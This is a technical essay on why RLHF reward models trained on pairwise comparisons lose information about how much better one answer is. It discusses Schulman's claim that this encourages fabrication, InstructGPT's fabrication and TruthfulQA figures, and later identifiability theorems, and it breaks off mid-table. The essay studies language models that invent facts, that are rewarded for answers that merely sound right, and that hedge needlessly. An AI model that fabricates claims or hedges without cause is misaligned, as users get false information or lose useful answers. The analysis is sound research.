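# Why reward models trained on pairwise preferences do not record how much better one answer is, and whether graded or penalty-based rewards make language models more factual

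## How a reward model is trained from comparisons, and what Schulman found missing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT, people compare a language model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each score is a single number for an answer to a given prompt. The reward model usually learns from records of which of two answers someone preferred, and those records do not show how strong the preference was.

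John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023 that this gap matters particularly for fabrication, in which a model makes up a false statement and presents it as fact (many papers call this hallucination). He thought a reward that penalized fabrication more heavily could reduce it. Testing his argument requires working out mathematically what information comparisons contain and running experiments on models trained with other rewards.

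### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard public description of the method. It explains how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 had only been pretrained, which means it had learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Such a model may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because both occur in real text.

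The team began with supervised tuning. Labellers from a group of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. Researchers also call this step behaviour cloning because the model copies what a demonstrator did.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons before the team dropped ties. Each remaining comparison consisted of a prompt, two answers, and which of the two the labeller preferred.

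The reward model learned from these pairs. It started as a language model, but its last layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next word, was replaced with one that produces a single number. The last step trained the supervised model further. In this step the model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that came without human answers, and the reward model scored each answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm Schulman and others had published in 2017, then adjusted the policy to make answers with better scores more likely.

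### From a choice to a score

A labeller supplies a choice and the reward model has to supply a number. The Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects the two. It takes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B, given prompt x, to be

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The further A's score lies above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1.

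Training then searches for scores under which the recorded choices were likely. For a pair in which the labeller preferred answer w to answer l, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)),

with the natural logarithm. Three values show its shape.

| Score of preferred answer minus score of the other | Predicted probability of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
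| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

Raising the score difference from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.38, while raising it from 1 to 3 lowers the loss by only 0.26. If the reward model scores the rejected answer 3 points higher, the loss is 3.05. Training therefore adjusts the reward model most for pairs it gets wrong, and hardly at all for pairs it already separates well.

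In this formula, the labeller's choice determines only which score is subtracted from the other. Suppose that in one pair the worse answer misdates a treaty by a year, and in another the worse answer invents the treaty. Both pairs enter the loss in the same form. The gaps between the fitted scores will still differ in size, because the reward model has to fit thousands of choices at once, but that does not establish what the gaps measure. The formula also does not set a zero point, since adding 5 to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set it by hand, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

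### Why developers asked for comparisons

Having people score answers would be a more direct way to teach a model to score them, but it is hard to get different people to score alike. Two labellers who agree on which answer is better may still score it differently, one giving it a 4 and the other a 6. A model trained on those scores learns the labellers' habits with the scale along with the quality of the answers. Choosing the better of two answers requires no shared scale, though people still often disagree. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices with about the same accuracy, 72.4%, but its accuracy fell to 69.6% for labellers whose choices it had not trained on.

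InstructGPT's labellers also gave absolute scores. They first rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction. They then ranked the answers in the same interface. The 1-to-7 scores gave a rough measure of preference strength (how much better one answer is than another), but the team used them to evaluate its models and trained the reward model on the rankings alone.

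### What the policy then maximises

Reinforcement learning could simply push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. That goes wrong, because the reward model has seen only a tiny part of all possible answers and may give a strange one a high score by mistake. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a charge for moving away from the supervised model. The policy π trains to raise the average, over prompts x and its own answers y, of

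r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π₀ is the supervised model and β sets the price. The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, the logarithm is positive when the policy has become more likely than the supervised model to give this answer, and its average over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hence the name KL penalty.

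InstructGPT's β was 0.02. An answer that the policy had made ten times as likely as before therefore lost 0.02 × 2.30, or about 0.05 points of reward, and one that it had made a thousand times as likely lost about 0.14. These penalties are small compared with a score gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. The main version of InstructGPT also rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text well. The team added this term because, without it, the models' scores on public language benchmarks fell.

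To pick the better of two answers, a reward model only needs to score them in the right order. The sizes of the scores begin to matter here because the policy is trained to raise its average score. Guessing at facts gains a little on most prompts and loses on a few, so whether it raises the average depends on how large the losses are.

### Schulman's argument

Schulman knew the method unusually well when he gave the talk, "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT". He had co-written the InstructGPT paper, and Manke, introducing an interview with him for Berkeley News, described him as the leader of the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. The technology news site The Decoder reported the talk in some detail.

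Schulman's starting point was that supervised tuning teaches behaviour more than it teaches facts. He pictured the pretrained network as holding a kind of graph of facts, and tuning as learning a function that reads from it. If the tuning data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", and the network already holds that fact, it learns to report what it holds. But if the data also include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", never occurred in pretraining, the network learns to make up an answer, even though the one the demonstrator wrote is true. Labellers cannot avoid this by taking care, because they do not know which facts the network holds. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one, as developers were then doing with ChatGPT's answers.

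Goldberg (2023) restated and extended the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A fair objection in the comments under his post is that tuning usually changes all of a network's weights, so it may well add the fact about *Solo* to the network, just as pretraining would have done. Goldberg's post already allows for this. He wrote that memorising the single pair does no harm, but developers tune a model in the hope that it will generalise, and from many such pairs it learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The disagreement is therefore over how much a given tuning run adds knowledge and how much it instils this habit, and neither Goldberg nor the commenters offered a measurement.

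Schulman said in the talk that language models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. If so, a model already has the information it needs to hedge. The tuning data should then include answers that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error, so that the model learns how to give such replies. Imitation cannot teach it when to give them, because the demonstrator does not know what the model knows.

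Reinforcement learning could teach a model to hedge according to its own internal estimate of whether it knows the answer, because it scores the model's own answers. Guesses made without knowledge are mostly wrong and would score badly over time, while answers the network can support would score well. Schulman described this as learning the boundaries of a behaviour. Goldberg pointed out that reinforcement learning can't strengthen "I don't know" if the model never says it, so some supervised examples have to come first.

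According to The Decoder's summary of Schulman's point, OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no effective signal of how much better, more informative or more correct it was. To learn when to hedge, a policy needs more than the ranking of a right answer, an admission of ignorance and a wrong answer, because whether a half-sure model should answer depends on the size of the gaps between their rewards. Goldberg described one possible scale, with very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for incorrect answers. He added that this "is not easy to get right", and he worried that a model might learn to say "I don't know" far too often.

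Two of InstructGPT's mistakes fit this argument. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175-billion-parameter model replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model had picked up that preference. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the same model accepted the premise and reported what "some experts believe". It had learned to hedge but not when to hedge, as one would expect if the reward records which answer was preferred and little else. However, the team chose these two prompts as illustrations, and it attributed the second mistake to a shortage of false-premise questions in the training data.

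Schulman named other difficulties that a graded reward would not fix. Long answers tend to mix true and false claims, in the extreme case with one error in a hundred lines of code, and some mislead without stating anything untrue. Labellers often lack the information to check a claim, so RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". If a labeller doesn't notice that a citation is invented, asking how much better the answer is will only record how strongly they hold a mistaken preference. Later in 2023, in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman described the whole method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Missing preference strength and mistaken preferences are separate problems in that chain, and it is easy to confuse them in an experiment on richer rewards.

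### InstructGPT's fabrication figures

Results that seem at first to contradict Schulman have been part of the argument since 2023. They come from a table in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of its new models, which compared GPT-3, a version with supervised tuning alone, and InstructGPT. OpenAI gave these figures:

| | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning only | InstructGPT |
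|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication on customers' prompts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Fabrication fell by more than four fifths with imitation training, which Schulman says teaches models to fabricate, and the model trained with RLHF fabricated more than twice as often as the one trained without it. A commenter under Goldberg's post raised this objection within days. Another replied that the paper's graph pools models of different sizes, and interpreted the results for each size as showing that RLHF did worse only in the largest model.

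A better reply is that the first row covers only closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text. Labellers counted a detail as fabricated if it was not in that text. Schulman's mechanism concerns questions that a model must answer from memory, and Goldberg expressly excluded tasks that supply their own text from the argument. In summarising, the demonstrator and the model have the same facts available, so imitation should work well, and it did.

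TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions about the real world, many of which invite a popular misconception, is closer to the case Schulman had in mind. RLHF did better on it on average, but the detailed results in Ouyang et al. depend on the prompt. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the largest supervised model gave true answers 51.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT model 71.2%. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the supervised model gave true answers more often (85.2% against 61.0%), though InstructGPT still gave more answers that were both true and informative (31.5% against 20.6%).

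The rise from 7.8% to 17.2% cannot be attributed to the missing strength of preference either. The contractors had instructions to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, and the team reversed that priority only for its final evaluations. A reward model that learned from such rankings would favour a fuller answer with an invented detail over a bare, accurate one, however finely it graded them. RLHF also did not start from the supervised model in the table. That model had gone through its demonstrations 16 times, while the one RLHF started from had gone through them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. The figures show that a model trained with RLHF can fabricate more than a supervised model does, even while people prefer its answers overall. Testing Schulman's claim would require training two policies on the same judgements, one with the strength of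 preference and one without, and OpenAI did not run that comparison.

### Rewards in use in 2026

Developers no longer rely on learned preference scores alone. A sample outline in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards alongside supervised and preference tuning. This method suits tasks where a program can check the result, either by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. For work that no program can check, developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria against which another language model grades each answer. Developers still use preference training as well. According to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a conference talk, the speaker, Almeida, said that the behaviour of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming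 agent, still reflects RLHF.

These newer rewards don't require a labeller to judge how much better one answer is, but someone still has to choose the numbers. A checker marks an answer right or wrong, and the developer decides how heavily to penalize a wrong answer and whether to penalize "I don't know" less. A rubric expresses the same decision as a weight, the number of points an answer loses for an invented fact.

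## What comparisons determine and what they leave open

A reward model trained on comparisons also produces numbers, without anyone choosing them by hand, which suggests an objection to Schulman's complaint. If the reward model gives one answer 2.1 and another 1.1, the difference of 1 looks like a measure of how much better the first answer is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference has a definite meaning, and it affects what the policy learns.

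### Score differences as log-odds

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability that people prefer A to B. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds in favour of A, so a score difference is a log-odds. If 73% of labellers choose A, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the difference is about 1. If 95% choose A, the odds are 19 to 1 and the difference is about 2.9. Scores fitted to such frequencies separate a narrow preference from an overwhelming one, which a bare ranking cannot do.

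The differences then set how far training shifts the policy. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the objective that InstructGPT's training used, reward minus a KL penalty, and asks which policy would maximise it if training could reach any policy at all. The candidate is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the objective on a prompt works out as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Comparing two answers to the same prompt makes Z(x) cancel:

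π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp( (r(A) − r(B))/β ).

With β = 1, the score differences for 73% and 95% agreement multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the other by 2.7 and 19. With β = 0.1, they multiply them by about 21,000 and 6 trillion. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, even a score lead of 0.2, which corresponds to being chosen 55% of the time, multiplies the odds by 22,000. The optimum then gives nearly all the probability to the top answer, even when its lead is small. Real training runs stop far short of this optimum, and during training the push towards an answer grows with its score.

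Ranking sampled answers correctly is enough to pick the best one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs to provide only this ranking, because stretching or squeezing the scores does not change which answer is best. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) contains a matching result for trained policies when the temperature, which plays the role of β, is zero. In both cases the policy can give the best answer to every prompt. How much better one answer is than another matters when the policy has to give up something on one prompt to gain on another, or cannot distinguish which of its possible answers is true.

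The objection refutes the simplest version of the claim, that comparisons show only which answer ranks higher. Whether a reward model's scores measure how much better an answer is depends on what choice frequencies measure and whether the data contain any.

### How often and how much

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses two pairs of answers to separate how often people prefer an answer from how much better it is. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs. If 99% do so in each, the Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs a reward difference of 4.6, and training moves the odds on the two prompts by the same factor. The paper illustrates the harm with one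 model that repairs a medical error worth 100 units and another that makes two small improvements worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three but is a much worse choice.

The score differences for spelling errors are so large because of what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about disagreement. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the model: each answer has a fixed true value, each labeller adds a personal bias to each value and picks the answer with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. A choice rate of 73% then means the gap in value outweighs the difference in bias for 73% of labellers, and the score difference is the gap in value measured in units of labellers' bias.

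That unit is unlikely to be the same for every pair. If two answers differ only in a typo, raters have almost no other reason to prefer either one, so the answer without the typo wins almost every time, even though the gap in quality is trivial. Tastes differ much more over two competent essays written from opposite angles, so the better essay may win only 60% of the time even when the gap matters a good deal to most readers.

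The assumption has some basis. Sun and colleagues cite psychological research to support the idea that people find it harder to tell two options apart when their values are close. If two answers differ in only one respect, such as how completely they cover a list of facts, people should choose the better one more often as the difference grows. The problem arises when one scale has to cover typos, omissions and poisonous advice.

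Even if the noise had the same size everywhere, its shape would matter. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) gives the general rule. If an answer's appeal is its value plus random noise with density f and cumulative distribution F, an answer that is better by t wins with probability

ξ(t) = ∫ F(x + t) f(x) dx.

The distribution of the noise determines ξ, and therefore how frequencies are converted back into gaps. A logistic distribution for the difference in noise gives the Bradley-Terry model, and a normal distribution gives the older model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone.

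| Share who choose the better answer | Gap if the noise difference is logistic | Gap if it is normal |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 |

Each column's units are arbitrary, but the ratios within a column don't depend on them. A pair with 99.9% agreement has a gap 6.9 times as large as a pair with 73% agreement under the logistic assumption, and 5.0 times as large under the other. Researchers prefer the logistic version for reasons unrelated to how much an improvement is worth. According to Sun and colleagues, the reasons are that it fits better in practice and is mathematically convenient.

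### One label per pair

Most preference data do not show how often people prefer one answer to another. Each pair of answers has a single label, which cannot show whether 55% or 99% of people would have agreed. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. The Arena had compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million votes, over 26,000 per model on average, so its operators can estimate each model's win rate closely. Reward modelling compares individual answers instead. A typical dataset of N answers has N/2 comparisons, so each answer is compared only once, whereas estimating N separate scores takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. A ranking like those used to train InstructGPT compares an answer with several others, but it still contains each pair only once.

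A reward model gets around this by using labels from similar pairs. It computes the score from features of the prompt and answer, so thousands of single labels together determine a modest number of weights. The best theoretical support for the objection comes from Sun and colleagues. They prove that if the true reward varies smoothly with the features and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, then with enough comparisons the learned score differences approach the true ones.

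A reward model trained this way learns frequencies across pairs. Suppose that in 73 of every 100 pairs the labeller chose the answer with more detail, and that nothing else distinguished the answers. The reward model will score extra detail at about 1 point, whether all of those labellers cared intensely about it or none did. The size of the score reflects how reliably a feature predicts the choice. A typo predicts the choice very reliably because anyone can see it, while a wrong dosage predicts it reliably only among labellers who check dosages.

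A theorem by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, makes the same point from another direction. They begin with the data and assume no hidden scores. What a set of comparisons encodes, they show, is the probability of preferring one answer to another for each prompt and pair. If the winning and losing answers to a prompt come independently from two sources, then Bradley-Terry scores reproduce these probabilities exactly, and the score of an answer is

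r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing that answer as a winner and as a loser. Developers can arrange this on purpose by having a strong model write every winner and a weak model every loser. The score then measures how typical an answer is of the strong model. A stock phrase that only the strong model uses could earn as large a bonus as a correct fact.

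Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores fits the probabilities exactly, training finds the closest fit it can, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The sizes of the scores then depend partly on which answers the developer chose to compare.

### When one answer always wins

A further difficulty appears when the labels for a pair all agree. Suppose a share p of the labels favour answer A, and d is the score difference. The average loss is

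−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d),

and its slope is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(d) = p, which gives the log-odds again. If p = 1, however, the slope is negative at every finite d. Raising the difference from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005, and raising it further always cuts the loss a little more. The best-fitting difference is infinite.

This is common, because a pair with only one label is always unanimous. If each answer had its own freely adjustable score, training would drive the two scores in every such pair apart without limit. The gaps stay finite because the model scores every answer with the same weights, training ends after a pass or two through the data, and developers sometimes penalise large scores. These design choices therefore help set the size of the gaps, although they contain no information about how strongly anyone preferred one answer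 to the other.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, raised this problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on comparisons, treating β · log(π/π₀) as an answer's score. If one answer always wins, the best-fitting score difference is infinite, so the losing answer's probability goes to zero however large β, the weight on the KL penalty, is. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the version given in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), training pulls the score difference for each labelled pair towards 1/2. In a small artificial experiment, Azar and colleagues found that DPO could overfit where IPO did not.

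IPO keeps the differences finite but does not recover preference strength, because every label has the same target. When labels conflict, the squared loss is lowest at a difference of p − 1/2, where p is the agreement rate. The difference is 0.23 for 73% agreement and 0.45 for 95%, a ratio of about 2. The Bradley-Terry model gives a ratio of about 3. Two developers with identical data can therefore get differently spaced scores by choosing different loss functions.

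### Constants, scale and noise

The problems so far come from limited data or doubtful assumptions, but some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sets out a general way to deal with it. The first step is to find every change to a reward function that would leave the data exactly the same. The ambiguity is harmless if none of these changes would alter the decision the reward is used for.

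The missing zero point does not affect the policy π*. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt multiplies the exponentiated scores and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. Because the constant can differ between prompts, score levels on different prompts are not comparable. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of data that compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. A poem that scores 3 is then not necessarily better than a program that scores 2. Score differences within each prompt may still be comparable across prompts, and those differences decide trade-offs.

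Changes of scale are more serious. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that predict, for each answer, both an average value r and the amount of noise s around it. With normal noise, the probability that people prefer A to B is

Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number changes nothing in this formula, so no quantity of comparisons can separate the size of the values from the size of the noise. The Bradley-Terry model escapes only because it fixes the size of the noise in advance.

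Using the same multiplier for all prompts would be harmless, since it amounts to using a different β. But the formula compares two answers to the same prompt, so the multiplier can also differ from prompt to prompt. If the spelling correction has a value of 0.1 with noise of 0.03 for each answer, and the medical correction has a value of 100 with noise of 30, both corrections win 99% of the time. The comparisons don't show that the medical correction is worth a thousand times as much, which is the information needed when a policy must choose between the two.

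To restore the missing information, Fang and colleagues add labels on single answers. Each label records whether the answer's quality exceeds a fixed threshold, and two thresholds are enough. With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has a value of 1 and a noise of 1. If it clears the lower one only 60% of the time and the upper one still 50%, its value is unchanged but its noise is about 4. Fang and colleagues got these labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. If people supplied them, they would have to apply the same standard of "good enough" to a medical question and a request for a limerick. Developers asked for comparisons partly to avoid that sort of shared scale.

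Known strengths of preference can also determine the scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers comparison scores equal to the reward gap minus a margin, divided by an unknown scale for the prompt. The margin depends on the stated strength of preference. Take three answers, A, B and C. Adding the scores for A over B and B over C, then subtracting the score for A over C, cancels the rewards and leaves only the margins and the scale. If the margins are 1, 1 and 3, the result is 1 divided by the scale, so the scale can be calculated. If they are 1, 1 and 2, the margins cancel too and the scale remains unknown. The proof requires the margins to be fixed in advance in the same units as the reward, so the information about the scale comes from whoever set them.

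### Labellers who do not see the difference

Noise can also vary because people pay attention to some things and miss others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = d + m · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the labeller would find after careful thought, m is how much attention the labeller gives to it, and d is a default, such as a liking for whichever answer comes first or looks more familiar. The Bradley-Terry model takes m to be the same for every pair and d to be zero.

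In Xing's terms, a comparison can be hard because the answers are close in value or because the difference between them is hidden. If 55% of labellers prefer an answer with a real citation to one with an invented citation, the log-odds are 0.2. With full attention (m = 1), the difference in value is also 0.2 and hardly matters. If labellers rarely look up citations and m is 0.05, the difference is 4. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults. With suitable defaults, any set of values will fit the data, so neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind can determine which values are correct. Fabrication tends to be hidden because, as Schulman noted, labellers often cannot check a claim.

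Uneven attention can even make a reward model rank answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The last figure is higher because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but if the three pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

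Xing looked for such inconsistency in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. If scores explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would sum to zero apart from chance. No scores could explain 4.2% of the variation, against 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). This rejects the Bradley-Terry model, but the misfit matters little in practice, because the best scores lose a few thousandths of a bit per vote. Xing notes that pooling different people and prompts could produce the same pattern, and it faded when he counted ties as half wins. The votes also rank whole language models, and single answers to single prompts may behave differently.

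A second dataset that Xing reanalysed shows directly that some people's choices are noisier than others'. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true size of every difference was known. For a difference of one step, the fitted curves imply that the least sensitive participant would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer. Taste plays no part in judging angles, so differences among people who label language model answers could be larger or smaller.

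*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) points out that an even split between two answers has several possible explanations. Half the labellers may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, every labeller may be wavering, or all of them may see a tie that the form did not let them report. Anonymous forced choices show the average direction of preference but cannot distinguish these cases. Asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, and allowing people to decline to choose reveals the hidden ties. Saravanan and colleagues prove this mathematically and check it on simulated data.

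If the disagreement is lasting, the fitted scores amount to a vote count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recounts a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley-Terry reward models in effect apply the Borda count, which ranks each option by its total number of pairwise wins. In the paper's example, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model favours red, though three of the five people put blue first. These totals count how many options each colour beats in each person's ranking and do not measure how much anyone likes it.

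### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum generalize the spelling and medical example. They define comparison data as records that one answer is at least as good as another, and they assume that a developer has preferences over whole models. They prove that no algorithm using only such data can pick the developer's favourite model for every set of available models and every possible preference.

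Two prompts are enough for the proof. Two models, M and S, behave identically except on a medical question and a request for a letter. On the medical question, M gives sound advice and S makes a dangerous error. On the letter, M makes spelling mistakes and S does not. A developer who cares more about the medical question prefers M, and one who cares more about the letter prefers S. Both agree that M's medical answer is better and that S's letter is better, so their comparison data are identical, and more labels would only repeat the same two judgments. An algorithm that receives identical data must return the same model to both developers, so one of them does not get the model they prefer.

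The theorem covers RLHF, DPO and any later method that uses the same data. The problem doesn't arise when each prompt is considered separately. If one model could give both M's medical answer and S's letter, both developers would choose it, and ranking the answers would be enough to find it. There is a conflict only because no available model gives both. Real networks force such choices because all their answers depend on the same weights. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

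However, this is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often an algorithm picks the wrong model on the prompts and preferences developers have in practice. It also assumes that labels contain no noise and that each label compares two fixed answers to one prompt. Changing either condition can restore the missing information.

### What noise, gambles and other prompts can add

Whitfill and Slocum's two developers produce identical data only because their labels are noiseless. With noisy labels, binary choices can reveal the size of a preference, because labellers pick the better answer more often when the gap is larger. Suppose that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the medical gap is 3 and the spelling gap 1 for one developer, with the sizes reversed for the other. The first developer's labellers will pick the better medical answer 95% of the time and the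 better letter 73% of the time, and the second developer's will do the opposite. Thirty labels on each pair would usually be enough to tell the developers apart.

Whitfill and Slocum answer this with the arguments about frequency and single labels. If both corrections win 99% of the time regardless of how much each is worth, the two developers' data are again the same. They also asked labellers directly how much improvements were worth, and the Bradley-Terry scores predicted those answers poorly. The dispute is therefore empirical and depends on whether labellers' errors and disagreements shrink in proportion to an improvement's importance.

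Choices between gambles can determine cardinal utilities even without noise, as the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s. Suppose a person can compare any two gambles, never ranks them in a circle, does not switch abruptly when the odds change slightly, and does not reverse a preference when the same third possibility is mixed into both gambles. Then each outcome can be given a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Only the zero point and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary.

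Suppose a labeller ranks three answers to a prompt, with A the best, B in the middle and C the worst. The labeller could then be asked to choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability q and C otherwise. If the labeller is indifferent at q = 0.9, B's value is nine tenths of the way from C's to A's. Each question requires only an ordinary binary choice, and halving the range of q each time locates the point of indifference to within a thousandth after ten questions.

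A reward model's scores are not utilities in this sense. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) says that RLHF assumes all preferences can be quantified. It traces this assumption to a tradition that includes von Neumann and Morgenstern, and contrasts it with some economists' view that preferences depend too much on their social setting to be measured. But RLHF's data come from choices between fixed answers, and *The Sign Estimator* notes in passing that its utilities concern outcomes that are certain, not gambles. The unit of Bradley-Terry scores comes from the noise in people's choices, and that of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities from the risks people accept, so there is no general reason for the two to agree.

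Deciding between M and S requires a gamble that spans both prompts, because gambles on a single prompt would give utilities in a unit specific to that prompt. For example, a developer could choose between a model that certainly fixes the spelling error and one that has a 1% chance of fixing the medical error and otherwise changes nothing. A developer who takes the 1% chance values the medical correction at more than 100 times the spelling correction.

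Like choices between gambles, choices between whole models could reveal how much better one answer is than another, because a policy is a collection of gambles, one for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum show that if preferences between models meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a reward function represents them, and that it is unique apart from one multiplier for all prompts and a constant for each. But these choices are hard to collect. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3, and they leave choices between lotteries to future work. People also tend to weigh losses differently from gains, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in prospect theory, so their choices between gambles may not meet the conditions.

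Comparisons between answers to different prompts are easier to collect, and Sun and colleagues observe that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both answers to respond to the same prompt. They argue for mixing prompts because it makes labels more accurate. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and larger differences are easier to judge. In their worked example, doubling a modest spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%.

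Comparisons between answers to different prompts can also show that one difference in quality matters more than another, even without noise in the labels. If a labeller ranks the dangerous medical answer below the misspelled letter, and the sound medical answer above the corrected letter, then the medical gap contains the spelling gap and must be larger. When the four answers do not nest in this way, their order does not determine which gap is larger. It is also unclear what labellers should judge when they compare answers to different prompts. They cannot infer from a developer's preference between models whether a good letter is better than good medical advice, because the user chooses which to ask for. Labellers would need some further standard, such as how much good or harm each answer does, and the result would depend on that standard.

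The table compares these kinds of data using Skalse and colleagues' test. For each kind, it shows which changes to the reward would leave even unlimited data unchanged, and whether the data are enough to choose between any two models.

| Data | Changes that leave the data as they are | Enough to choose between models? |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless choices between fixed answers to one prompt | Any change that keeps the order within each prompt | No |
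| Choice frequencies on one prompt, with known noise of the same size everywhere | A constant for each prompt | Yes |
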